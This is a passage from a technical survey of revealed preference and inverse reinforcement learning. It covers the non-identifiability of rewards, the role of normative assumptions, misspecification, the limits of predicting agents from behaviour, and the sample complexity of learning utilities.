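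In general, if *u*(*x*, *s*) is the utility of prize *x* in state *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability the person assigns to that state, her average utility is the sum of *p*(*s*) *u*(*x*, *s*) over the states. Her bets reveal only these products, so doubling the probability of one state relative to another and halving the utility of every prize in that state leaves her choices unchanged.

Watching the farmer learn may not separate her beliefs from her preferences either. Suppose a barometer gives a reading that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. A model in which she started from even odds and valued money equally in all weather predicts that she will now value the rain ticket at twice the dry ticket. In fact, the reading moves her odds of rain from 1:3 to 2:3, but money is worth three times as much to her in the rain, so she does value the rain ticket at twice the dry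 one. The two models make different predictions if she adopts someone else's probability outright. If she accepts a forecaster's figure of 50%, the even-odds model predicts that she will be indifferent between the tickets, while the real farmer will value the rain ticket at three times the dry one.

Beliefs inferred this way may also have little to do with what the agent knows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random. That wouldn't mean the agent had learned anything about its surroundings.

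### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about a person's reward without assuming anything about how rational the person is. Their observer knows the environment fully and knows what the person would do in every state, which is more than any real observer knows. The observer looks for a planner and a reward that together produce this policy. More data can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the person does. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, which data from other environments can often reduce.

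Their argument starts from the fact that, for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. For example, someone who goes to the gym every day might want above all to be unfit, but have a planner that sends them to the gym regardless.

Three pairs fit every possible policy:

- An *indifferent* planner, which produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is, paired with a reward of zero for everything.
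- A *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- The exact opposite of the greedy pair, in which the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Under these pairs, the person wants nothing, always succeeds, or always does the worst possible thing. As in the last pair, any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be replaced by the opposite reward and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, and the fit is the same.

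The observer in this setting already knows the whole policy, so the choice between pairs doesn't affect predictions. It does matter when a machine is supposed to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by *regret*, the difference between the best total payoff available and the payoff the machine achieves. They apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward with payoffs between −1 and 1 is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any such reward.

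This follows from comparing any reward with its opposite. The machine's regret under the original reward is the gap between its payoff and the best possible payoff, while its regret under the opposite reward is the gap between that same payoff and the worst possible one. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so at least one regret must be half that gap or more. Behind the locked door, for example, choosing at random limited the machine's average loss to 4.5 per date, half the largest possible loss of 9.

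### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that we can't separate preferences from beliefs and mistakes by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can produce it with a few extra lines of code that run the planner on the reward, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The three trivial pairs need only the policy's program and a few extra lines, so they are close to this minimum. Reversing the true pair also adds only a few lines to it.

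Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true pair is considerably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records only what people pay, so the true pair has to add what they would have paid without the error. People disagree about such judgements. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person's answer can change with the order of the questions.

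The argument depends on the programming language. If a language used the single character "0" to stand for the true pair, that pair would be the simplest. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward or finding the best action, take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but they leave the exact threshold to intuition.

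A difference of a few lines of code can make one pair much more probable than another, even when their lengths are "comparable". The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit. If the reversed pair needed 20 more bits than the true one, it would start out about a million times less probable. But the true pair isn't guaranteed to be shorter than the reversed one, and the trivial pairs may be shorter than both.

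Another objection is that the argument would rule out too much. Physicists also divide what they observe into two parts, laws and starting conditions, and a "law" that lists everything that ever happened fits any history. Simplicity rules out such a law because the list would be far longer than the real laws, and a list of everything a person does would likewise be much longer than a good account of why they do it. But the trivial pairs don't need a list, because they can include the shortest program for the behaviour. If that program calculates how to satisfy certain wishes, the indifferent planner contains the same calculation, and the wishes are part of the planner. A preference for simplicity might therefore lead an observer to the right mechanism without showing which part of it is the reward.

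Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three trivial pairs, but an observer could then divide the states into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

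The argument also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. An observer who could see how Alice decides might be able to explain her call. Her procedure could be to estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half, or to estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below half. Armstrong and Mindermann add that seeing the procedure helps only if the observer knows what each part of it represents, and that looking at a brain doesn't by itself reveal what its parts represent.

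### Adding assumptions and asking people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't get these from the observations. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The softmax formula is one such assumption, but it treats mistakes as random, whereas many human mistakes are systematic.

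An example from Steinhardt and Evans shows how much assumptions about mistakes can affect inferred preferences. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, the reward for finishing is unknown, and each day's delay reduces the reward slightly. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last. After six days, a model that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she finished it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it started. A second model, which also allowed for present bias, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

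*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the planner into a rule for turning observations into beliefs and a rule for turning beliefs into actions, and allows errors in both. A doctor who orders too many tests might overestimate the risk of disease or be unable to ignore a small risk. The results depend on which features of the planner the researcher assumes and which they estimate.

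An observer can also ask people what they believe. If the farmer says the chance of rain is 25%, and the observer trusts her, her indifference between the tickets shows that money is worth three times as much to her when it rains. Paying her for accuracy may make the answer worse, because the payment is another bet, and her response to it also depends on how much she values money in each kind of weather. Suppose she reports a probability *r* of rain and loses (1 − *r*)² in prize money if it rains and *r*² if it stays dry. Someone who values money equally in all weather does best by reporting their true belief. The farmer minimises 0.25 × 3 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.75 × *r*², so she does best by reporting 50%.

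### Menus and temptation

People sometimes reveal what they regard as a mistake by restricting their own future choices. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, analyses a dieter choosing between two restaurants that differ only in whether they serve dessert. The dieter picks the one without dessert, knowing that the smell of cake will be hard to resist.

Milli uses a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer in which each item has a *commitment utility c*, its value to the person when free of temptation, and a *temptation utility t*. Once in the restaurant, the person chooses the item with the highest *c* + *t*. Beforehand, the value of a menu is

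*U* = (the highest *c* + *t* on the menu) − (the highest *t* on the menu).

Suppose *c* is 3 for salad and 1 for cake, while *t* is 0 for salad and 4 for cake. If both are on the menu, the dieter eats cake, because *c* + *t* is 5 for cake and 3 for salad. That menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1, while a menu with only salad is worth 3, so the dieter prefers the restaurant without cake. Temptation can lower a menu's value even when the person resists it. If *t* for cake were 1, the dieter would choose salad from the full menu, but the menu would be worth only 3 − 1 = 2.

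What the dieter eats doesn't reveal any of this. Milli proves that for any record of meals, some other person with exactly the opposite commitment utilities would have eaten the same things. Here is one for the dieter who gives in:

| | Salad | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Dieter: commitment utility | 3 | 1 |
| Dieter: temptation utility | 0 | 4 |
| Cake lover: commitment utility | 1 | 3 |
| Cake lover: temptation utility | 2 | 2 |
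| Both: sum, which determines what they eat | 3 | 5 |

We can distinguish them by which restaurant they choose. The cake lover values the salad-only menu at 1 and the full menu at 5 − 2 = 3, and so chooses the restaurant that serves cake.

If there are no ties, comparing each of two items alone with the menu that contains both shows which item the person would eat and which is more tempting. If the dieter is indifferent between cake alone and the menu with both items, cake must be the item the dieter would eat and also the more tempting one. An observer can learn the ranking of all menus without asking about most of them, because a menu's value depends only on the item the person would eat and the most tempting item. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but at most 55 different pairings of the item eaten with the most tempting item.

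The menu-choice method relies on the normative assumptions that people foresee temptation correctly and aren't tempted when they choose a menu. A dieter who wrongly expected to resist the cake might see no harm in the full menu. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to menu choices, since a planner that always picks the worse menu, paired with the opposite reward, would fit those choices equally well.

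### Small errors in the assumed planner

Any assumption about the planner is likely to be slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the standard planner models before an observer infers the wrong reward. Some errors are harmless. For example, if the agent follows the softmax formula and the observer assumes twice the true noise level, the inferred differences in value are all twice their true size, but their order and proportions are correct.

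Other errors are serious, such as assuming the wrong discount factor. Suppose a landowner will pay at most 1 to plant a tree that will yield timber in 30 years. If her yearly discount factor is 0.9, the timber must be worth 1/0.9³⁰, or about 23.6, when she gets it. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer a value of about 4.7, roughly a fifth of the true value.

Rare slips can also mislead the observer. Suppose the values of two actions differ by 13.8 and the noise level is 1, so that a softmax agent would take the worse action about once in a million decisions. If the agent also chooses between the two at random once in every thousand decisions, it will take the worse action about once in 2,000, and the observer will infer a difference of only 7.6. The observer would infer the same difference if the true one were 100, so a change of a twentieth of a percentage point in behaviour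 can make the estimate too low by any amount. In a follow-up paper, Skalse and Abate concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Predictive accuracy is an unreliable guide to choosing the planner. Milli gives a numerical example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring aims. Suppose three people want A and six want B. Of those who want A, two do X and one does Y. Of those who want B, two do Y and four do Z. The first model matches these frequencies exactly, while the second swaps the frequencies of Y and Z among people who want B. Doing X or Z reveals the aim under both models, so their inferences differ only for the three people who do Y. If the observer assumes that A and B are equally common, the first model implies even odds that each of these people wants A or B. The second implies odds of 2 to 1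 on B, which is correct, because its error offsets the observer's mistake about how common each aim is. An observer who corrected that mistake would do better with the first model.

### An agent that is right about its training

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's behaviour outside training may be unpredictable, even if the observer knows what utility the agent maximises and knows that its world model correctly gives the effects of each of its decisions in training. They call such an agent *grounded*.

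Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways that nobody observes. Blood pressure has two levels, and types 1 and 4 are at the upper one. The AI is then put to work with patients who also take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at the upper level. The table shows two world models the AI might have, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one:

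| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Outcome in training (A, B) | Pressure fixed, model 1 (A, B) | Pressure fixed, model 2 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Lower | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | Lower | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Upper | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Lower | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models match everything that anyone could observe in training, where B is the better treatment. With blood pressure fixed, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8 under model 1, so the AI would choose B. Under model 2, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.4, so the AI would choose A. An observer who has watched the AI throughout its training can't tell which treatment it will choose when blood pressure is fixed.

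For types 1 and 4, the second drug changes nothing, so both models must agree about them. These types make up 40% of patients, and B's average advantage among them is 0.5, which contributes 0.2 to its overall advantage. For the other 60%, the AI might believe anything from a good outcome only with A to a good outcome only with B. The training data therefore limit B's overall advantage to the range from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

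The observer could rule out A if that whole range were above zero. If 80% of patients were already at the upper level, and B's advantage among them were still 0.5, its overall advantage would be at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the AI would have to choose B. In this example the share needs to be above two-thirds. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the general condition for ruling out a decision *d*\* in favour of *d* is

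*P*(*z*|*d*) *E*(*Y*|*z*, *d*) > *P*(*z*|*d*\*) *E*(*Y*|*z*, *d*\*) + 1 − *P*(*z*|*d*\*),

where *z* is the value that the change imposes, *P* is how often it occurred in training under each decision, and *E*(*Y*|…) is the average utility when it did. The left side is the least that *d* could be worth and the right side is the most that *d*\* could be worth. Bellot and colleagues prove that when no alternative *d* meets the condition, some world model that fits the data makes *d*\* the best choice. An agent is therefore more predictable when the new situation resembles something common in its training.

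Training in several environments can narrow the range. If the observer and the agent know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision. Small departures from the assumptions widen the range without making it useless. If the AI's beliefs about its training may be off by up to 0.1 in a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the lowest possible advantage of B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Bellot and colleagues can also derive limits for an AI that pursues a proxy for the utility the observer sees, provided the proxy is closely related to that utility. If the proxy is unrelated, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

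Some of an agent's beliefs can't be identified, however much of its behaviour the observer sees. Suppose the observer wants to know whether an AI believes that a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and people in that person's position average 0.7, the AI might believe that the change of group would make a difference of anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that an AI considers its decisions unfair or close to fair.

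### Competent agents reveal what they know

In apparent contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices.

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways, so that its first move shows which way it considers more likely to succeed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has the simplest version. Suppose an action works with probability 0.3, which the agent knows and the observer doesn't. The agent can meet its goal either by having the action work on the next try or by having it fail on each of the next three tries. The chances are 0.3 and 0.7³ = 0.343, so an optimal agent aims for the failures. If the goal requires four failures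 instead, their chance drops to 0.24 and the agent aims for the success. From these two decisions, the observer can infer that the probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. More goals of this kind would narrow the range further.

Richens and colleagues used a different set of goals, in which the agent bets on whether the number of successes in a long series of tries will be above or below some threshold. The threshold at which it switches sides reveals the probability. Their theorem allows for an agent that isn't optimal. If its chance of achieving any goal with up to *n* steps is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, the error in a transition probability *P* is at most

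√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For a probability of 0.3, goals of up to 101 steps and *δ* = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.07. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities, so its actions need not reveal anything about them.

That theorem covers agents that never randomise and always see the true state. Cifuentes extended it to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. A randomising agent must achieve more than half the best possible chance of success, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two ways of meeting each goal and reveal nothing. The result for agents with a partial view is less intuitive than it sounds, because Cifuentes defines the goals by the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without noticing. If the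 goals referred only to what the agent can see, it might not need to know the underlying state.

These theorems are compatible with the medical example. The model that Richens and colleagues extract gives the probability of each result of each action the agent can take, and Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI already has these probabilities right. The AI's two possible world models agree about every result of A and B, so even a perfect extraction would return the same probabilities for both. They differ over what would happen if something other than the AI's own treatments fixed the patient's blood pressure. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that transition probabilities can show that two features of a situation go together without showing which one causes the other, and that an agent can achieve its goals in a familiar environment without knowing which does. If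 fixing blood pressure were one of the AI's own actions, and the observer could set it goals that depended on the result, its choices would show which model it has.

The theorems also require that the observer choose the agent's goals and that the agent pursue them competently. An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants can't interpret its bets in this way, for the same reason that Alice's call has two explanations.

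### Choice and welfare

Even a complete explanation of someone's choices may not show what is good for them. Milli describes a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard and occasionally eats them. A household robot that treated every lapse as evidence of what the dieter wants might move the biscuits to the kitchen table. The Gul–Pesendorfer model explains both the hiding and the eating, but it is a value judgement to say that the hiding reflects the dieter's real interest. Someone else might think the dieter too strict and the biscuits harmless.

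People also act on false beliefs, as the person who takes the useless drug may do, and they sacrifice their own welfare for others. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine can influence the choices it learns from. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then observes their purchases may infer that they like the products. Its model could predict sales very well and still be wrong about whether the buyers are better off.

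## How many observations are needed

The results so far mostly concern what an observer could learn from unlimited data. An observer with a limited number of receipts or recordings also needs to know how quickly predictions and estimates improve with more data.

### Predicting the next purchase

Computer scientists usually study this question as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) defines PAC learning for purchases. Each day's prices and budget are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't need to know. The shopper buys the best bundle she can afford, and the learner sees the prices, the budget and the bundle. From *m* such observations, the learner must produce a rule that predicts a bundle for any prices and budget.

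The rule's error is the probability that, on a new draw from the same source, the predicted bundle is worth less to the shopper than the one she would buy. The learner must keep this error to at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, which allows for an unlucky sample. The sample complexity is the smallest number of observations, *m*, that achieves this for every source and every utility function in the class under study.

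This definition measures generalisation, so a learner can have zero error without recovering the utility function. Suppose a shopper can buy at most one unit each of tea and coffee, and she values tea three times as much as coffee. If tea has always cost between one and two times as much as coffee, she gets more for her money from tea and always buys it first. A learner who thinks she values tea 2.5 times as much as coffee and one who thinks she values it 100 times as much will both predict every purchase correctly, and so have zero error.

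### When utility can take any shape

In 2006 Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved that no finite number of observations is enough if the learner assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, as Zadimoghaddam and Roth explain in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012).

The proof uses the *fat-shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of budgets that a class of shoppers can *shatter*. The class shatters a set of budgets if there are two possible purchases for each budget and every way of choosing one per budget fits some shopper in the class. "Fat" means that the two purchases must differ by at least a fixed margin.

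This dimension is infinite for increasing, concave utility. Suppose both prices stay at 1 and income takes *m* different values between 10 and 20. At each income the shopper spends everything on good 1 or everything on good 2, which allows 2*ᵐ* patterns. None of them violates GARP, since only her income changes. By Afriat's theorem, an increasing, concave utility function fits each pattern, however large *m* is.

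Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely incomes and a coin toss has determined which good the shopper buys at each. After 100 observations, the learner has seen at most 100 of the incomes. It can only guess at the rest, so its error averages at least 45%. More observations would reduce the error for this source, but another source could have a million incomes or more, so no sample size is large enough for every source.

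Afriat's theorem is consistent with this, since it only guarantees a utility function that fits the purchases already made. In the example, one such function predicts good 1 at the next new income and another predicts good 2. Zadimoghaddam and Roth add that the function Afriat's method constructs takes as long to write down as the purchases, so it tends to overfit. Kübler and colleagues' bounds on demand narrow with enough purchases, but the number needed depends on the shopper, and a PAC learner needs one number that works for every shopper.

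The shoppers in the construction may move all their spending from one good to the other after a tiny change in income. Beigman and Vohra showed that a finite sample is enough if demand can't jump like this. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, extend their result to give an explicit number. They assume that purchases change by at most *L* times any change in prices and income. With *ℓ* goods, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of observations that suffices is

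(1/*ε*²) × (*L*/*ε*)^(*ℓ*+1),

where *ε* is now the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles. With ten goods, halving *ε* multiplies this number by 2¹³, or about 8,000.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that the proof never uses the assumption that the shopper maximises utility. A learner could predict an irrational shopper's purchases just as well, provided they changed smoothly with prices and income, so accurate predictions are not evidence that a shopper is maximising anything.

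The same reasoning shows how many purchases a GARP test needs to be informative. Once the sample is large enough, every smooth rule that fits the purchases is close to the shopper's actual rule. If her rule is far from any rational one, no rational rule will fit and her purchases will fail the test. Gauthier and colleagues simulated shoppers who deviated from rationality when buying four goods. When the deviation was half as large, detecting it 90% of the time took about 37% more purchases. The corresponding worst-case formula allows for a 64-fold increase, so such formulas can greatly overstate the data needed in a typical case. They also depend on *L*, which a researcher may not know.

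### Assuming a formula for utility

A learner who assumes a formula for utility needs far fewer observations. The simplest formula is linear, in which each good has a fixed value per unit and the values add up. If one unit of each good is for sale, the shopper ranks the goods by value per dollar and buys them in that order until her budget runs out.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method learns the ratio of values for each pair of goods. If apples cost 3 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys more apples, then apples are worth at least 1.5 times as much to her as pears. If she buys more pears on a day when apples cost 4 and pears cost 2, apples are worth at most twice as much. The learner can then predict which fruit she will buy first unless the price ratio falls between 1.5 and 2. With *d* goods there are about *d*² pairs, so keeping the total error below *ε* means keeping the error for each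 pair below about *ε*/*d*². This takes roughly *d*²/*ε* observations.

Balcan and colleagues reduced this to roughly *d*/*ε*. For 10 goods and a 5% error, that is on the order of 200 observations instead of 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Fewer observations are needed because ten values determine all the ratios.

In their proof, Balcan and colleagues treat the problem as *multi-class classification*, the task of assigning one of several labels to each case, such as labelling photographs by the animal they show. Each case is a set of prices and a budget, and its label is the bundle the shopper buys. A bundle's score is the sum of its quantities weighted by the unknown values, and the correct label is the affordable bundle with the highest score. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, looks for values that make each observed bundle score clearly higher than every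 alternative. There can be a huge number of alternatives, but the method only has to check the highest-scoring one, which Balcan and colleagues show how to find quickly by moving money from one good to another.

About *d* of the observations are enough to determine the values this method finds. It would find the same values without the remaining observations, so its success in predicting them is evidence that it will predict new ones. Balcan and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about (*d* − 1)/*ε* observations in the worst case.

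*Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound for any agent that maximises a weighted sum of *d* features. After *T* observed choices, the error is at most 2(*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*T* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With ten features, 520 observed choices are enough to keep the error at or below 5% with 95% confidence.

The bound counts a prediction as correct if the agent's choice is among the options that the fitted weights rank highest, even if many options tie. In an example from Fatemi and colleagues, an expert sets two dials between −1 and 1. The expert always turns the first dial to 1, and turns the second to −1 or 1 depending on the situation. Weights that rank all settings of the second dial equally fit every choice, but they can't predict where the expert will set it. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this by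 choosing weights well inside the set that fits the data, so that ties are unlikely.

Balcan and colleagues also studied three other formulas:

- *Piecewise-linear* utility lets the value of a good fall in steps, so the first half-kilo of rice can be worth more than the second.
- *CES* utility (constant elasticity of substitution) has a parameter *ρ* for how easily one good replaces another.
- *Leontief* utility applies to goods that the shopper uses in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes.

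The table shows how many observations each formula requires, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In the last column, the learner sets the prices and budget and wants to find the utility function exactly, assuming each of its parameters can be written in *b* bits.

| Utility | Random prices | Prices set by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *d*/*ε* | *bd* |
| Piecewise-linear, up to *κ* steps per good | *κd*/*ε*, if the lengths of the steps are known | *bκd* |
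| CES | *d*/*ε*, if *ρ* is known | A fixed number |
| Leontief | A fixed number | A fixed number |

One purchase can reveal all the proportions in a Leontief function. For CES utility with two goods, two purchases can be enough. If the shopper buys less than a full unit of each good, the ratio *r* of their weights satisfies

*r* = (price ratio) × (quantity ratio)^(1 − *ρ*).

Suppose she buys four times as much of good 1 as of good 2 when the prices are equal, and equal amounts of both when good 1 costs twice as much. The second purchase gives *r* = 2, and the first then gives *ρ* = 1/2. The learner now knows what she would buy at any prices, provided the formula is right.

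If the formula is only approximately right, more data can reduce the error but not eliminate it. Balcan and colleagues show that if the best linear utility function mispredicts a share *η* of the shopper's purchases, a learner can still get the error down to *η* + *ε*. Extra observations reduce *ε* but not *η*.

### Choosing the prices

A learner who sets the prices can learn much faster than one who observes purchases at random prices. Suppose the learner wants to know the value ratio of two goods, which lies between 0 and 1. A purchase narrows the range of possible values only if the price ratio falls inside that range, which happens less often with random prices as the range shrinks. Getting the range down to 1% takes on the order of 100 purchases at random prices. A learner who always sets the price ratio at the midpoint halves the range each time and needs only seven purchases.

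*Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2020) studies shoppers who have no fixed budget but want at most *k* goods. Such a shopper buys the goods whose value most exceeds their price. When *k* is 1, the seller sees only which good she prefers at the given prices. Setting every price at the midpoint of its range would then be inefficient, because one purchase reveals little about the values of the other goods.

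Their *biased binary search* first finds the value of one good, the reference good, and prices it slightly below that value. It then prices every other good near the top of its possible range. If the shopper buys the reference good, the seller learns a little about all the others, because each must be worth roughly its price or less. If she buys another good, the seller learns a lot about that one, because its value must be near the top of its range. The search sets prices so that both outcomes are about equally informative.

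If there are *n* goods with whole-number values up to *W*, and *k* is small compared with *n*, the search takes about

*n* log *W* / (*k* log(*n*/*k*)) + *n*/*k*

purchases. With 1,000 goods, values up to 1,000 and a shopper who wants only one good, that is about 2,000 purchases. Searching for each value separately would take about 10,000. Zhang and Conitzer prove that no method can do with fewer purchases than either of the two terms, apart from smaller corrections.

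The seller recovers the shopper's values and can also predict her purchases. Recovery is possible because the seller can offer prices at which competing theories of her values imply different purchases. It also gives the shopper a reason to mislead the seller, since pretending to want a good less than she does may get her a lower price later. Zhang and Conitzer note that a suitable auction rule can remove this incentive.

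### Learning rewards from demonstrations

For sequences of decisions, a single observation is a *demonstration*, a recording of an agent's states and actions from start to finish. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved how quickly a common method of inverse reinforcement learning recovers an agent's reward as the number of demonstrations *n* grows. The method models the agent as making softmax choices over a fixed number of steps, with a reward that is a weighted sum of *d* known features. The theorem assumes that the learner knows how actions affect the state. It also assumes that the weights are identified, meaning that any change in them would change the agent's behaviour.

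The theorem measures error in two ways. One is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much the predicted distribution of demonstrations differs from the true one. The other is the squared error in the weights, with the error in each direction scaled by how strongly that direction affects behaviour. Both fall in proportion to 1/*n*, while earlier bounds on prediction error fell only in proportion to 1/√*n*. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore requires 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times as many.

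The measure is a squared error, so the error in the weights falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations.

The way the theorem scales the error matters even more. Suppose an agent with a noise level of 1 repeatedly chooses between two actions and picks the better one with probability *p*. After *n* choices, the squared error in the learner's estimate of the difference in reward is typically about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)). Getting the typical error down to 0.2 takes 100 choices if *p* is 0.5, but about 25,000 if *p* is 0.999, because the agent so rarely takes the worse action. The theorem's measure multiplies the squared error by *p*(1 − *p*), which gives 1/*n* in both cases. A learner can therefore do well on this measure while knowing very little about parts of the reward that barely affect behaviour in the demonstrations.

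Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the model is correct and each action's outcome is certain, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate than 1/*n*, up to logarithmic factors. When outcomes are random, they don't know whether any practical method achieves the best possible rate. The 1/*n* bounds also apply when no reward in the assumed class fits the agent, but the estimates then converge to the weights that best imitate its behaviour, which may not reflect what it wants.

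Foster and colleagues had already shown that a learner who copies the agent's policy directly, without inferring a reward, can also achieve a 1/*n* rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that inverse reinforcement learning works better when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated. Copying is better when the policy has the simpler description.

### Learning while giving advice

An opponent, rather than chance or the learner, may determine the options. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization* describes a method for predicting what a shopper with linear utility will buy. The method makes only a limited number of mistakes, even if the opponent picks each day's prices to cause them.

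*Online inverse linear optimisation* is a more general version of this problem. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a junior doctor learning from a senior one. For each patient, the junior doctor recommends one of the available treatments and then sees which one the senior doctor chooses. Each treatment has *d* attributes, such as its effectiveness and cost, and the senior doctor gives each attribute a fixed weight that the junior never sees. The loss on a patient is how much worse the recommendation was than the senior doctor's choice, judged by the senior doctor's weights. *Regret* is the total loss over all patients. In the theory, the weights form a vector of length at most 1, as do each treatment's attributes, so no single loss is greater than 2.

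Bärmann and colleagues showed in 2017 that a learner can keep the regret after *T* rounds below a multiple of √*T*, so the average per round approaches zero, though the total can keep growing. In general, online learning with linear losses cannot beat the √*T* rate, but *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that a better bound is possible here because the learner sees the best option on each menu, which is unusually informative about the weights. By 2021 researchers had a bound proportional to *d* log *T*.

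In 2026, new results bounded the total loss by a polynomial in *d* that does not depend on *T*. Dewasurendra proved a bound proportional to *d*, and Cai and colleagues achieved the same with a fast method. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reduced the bound to a multiple of √*d*, but with a constant of about two million and no guarantee of a practical running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gave a polynomial-time method that keeps the total loss below 13√*d*. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 found the proof, which has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

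No method can guarantee a total loss that grows more slowly than √*d*. Suppose a separate coin toss sets each weight to 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, and each of the first *d* menus tests a different weight by offering +1 or −1 of that attribute alone. The learner can't infer the current weight from earlier menus, so it is wrong half the time. Each mistake loses 2/√*d*, so the expected loss is 1/√*d* per menu and √*d* in total. With 100 attributes, the best guarantee on total loss over any number of menus is therefore between 10 and 130.

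These bounds hold for any sequence of menus, including one that changes suddenly. But they assume the learner sees the expert's choice after every recommendation and can correct its mistakes, so they don't guarantee transfer without that feedback. They also limit only the total loss, not when it occurs. If the first menu to test some attribute comes after 20 years, the learner may still get it wrong. Sakaue also points out that, under his bound, mistakes could continue forever while becoming smaller.

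Low regret doesn't require an accurate estimate of the weights either. Gupta and colleagues' method starts with an estimate of zero, which is at most 1 away from the true weights. After any number of rounds, their theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within about 1.46 of the true weights. The methods of Dewasurendra and Sakaue don't base their recommendations on a single estimate of the weights.

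### More data from the same source

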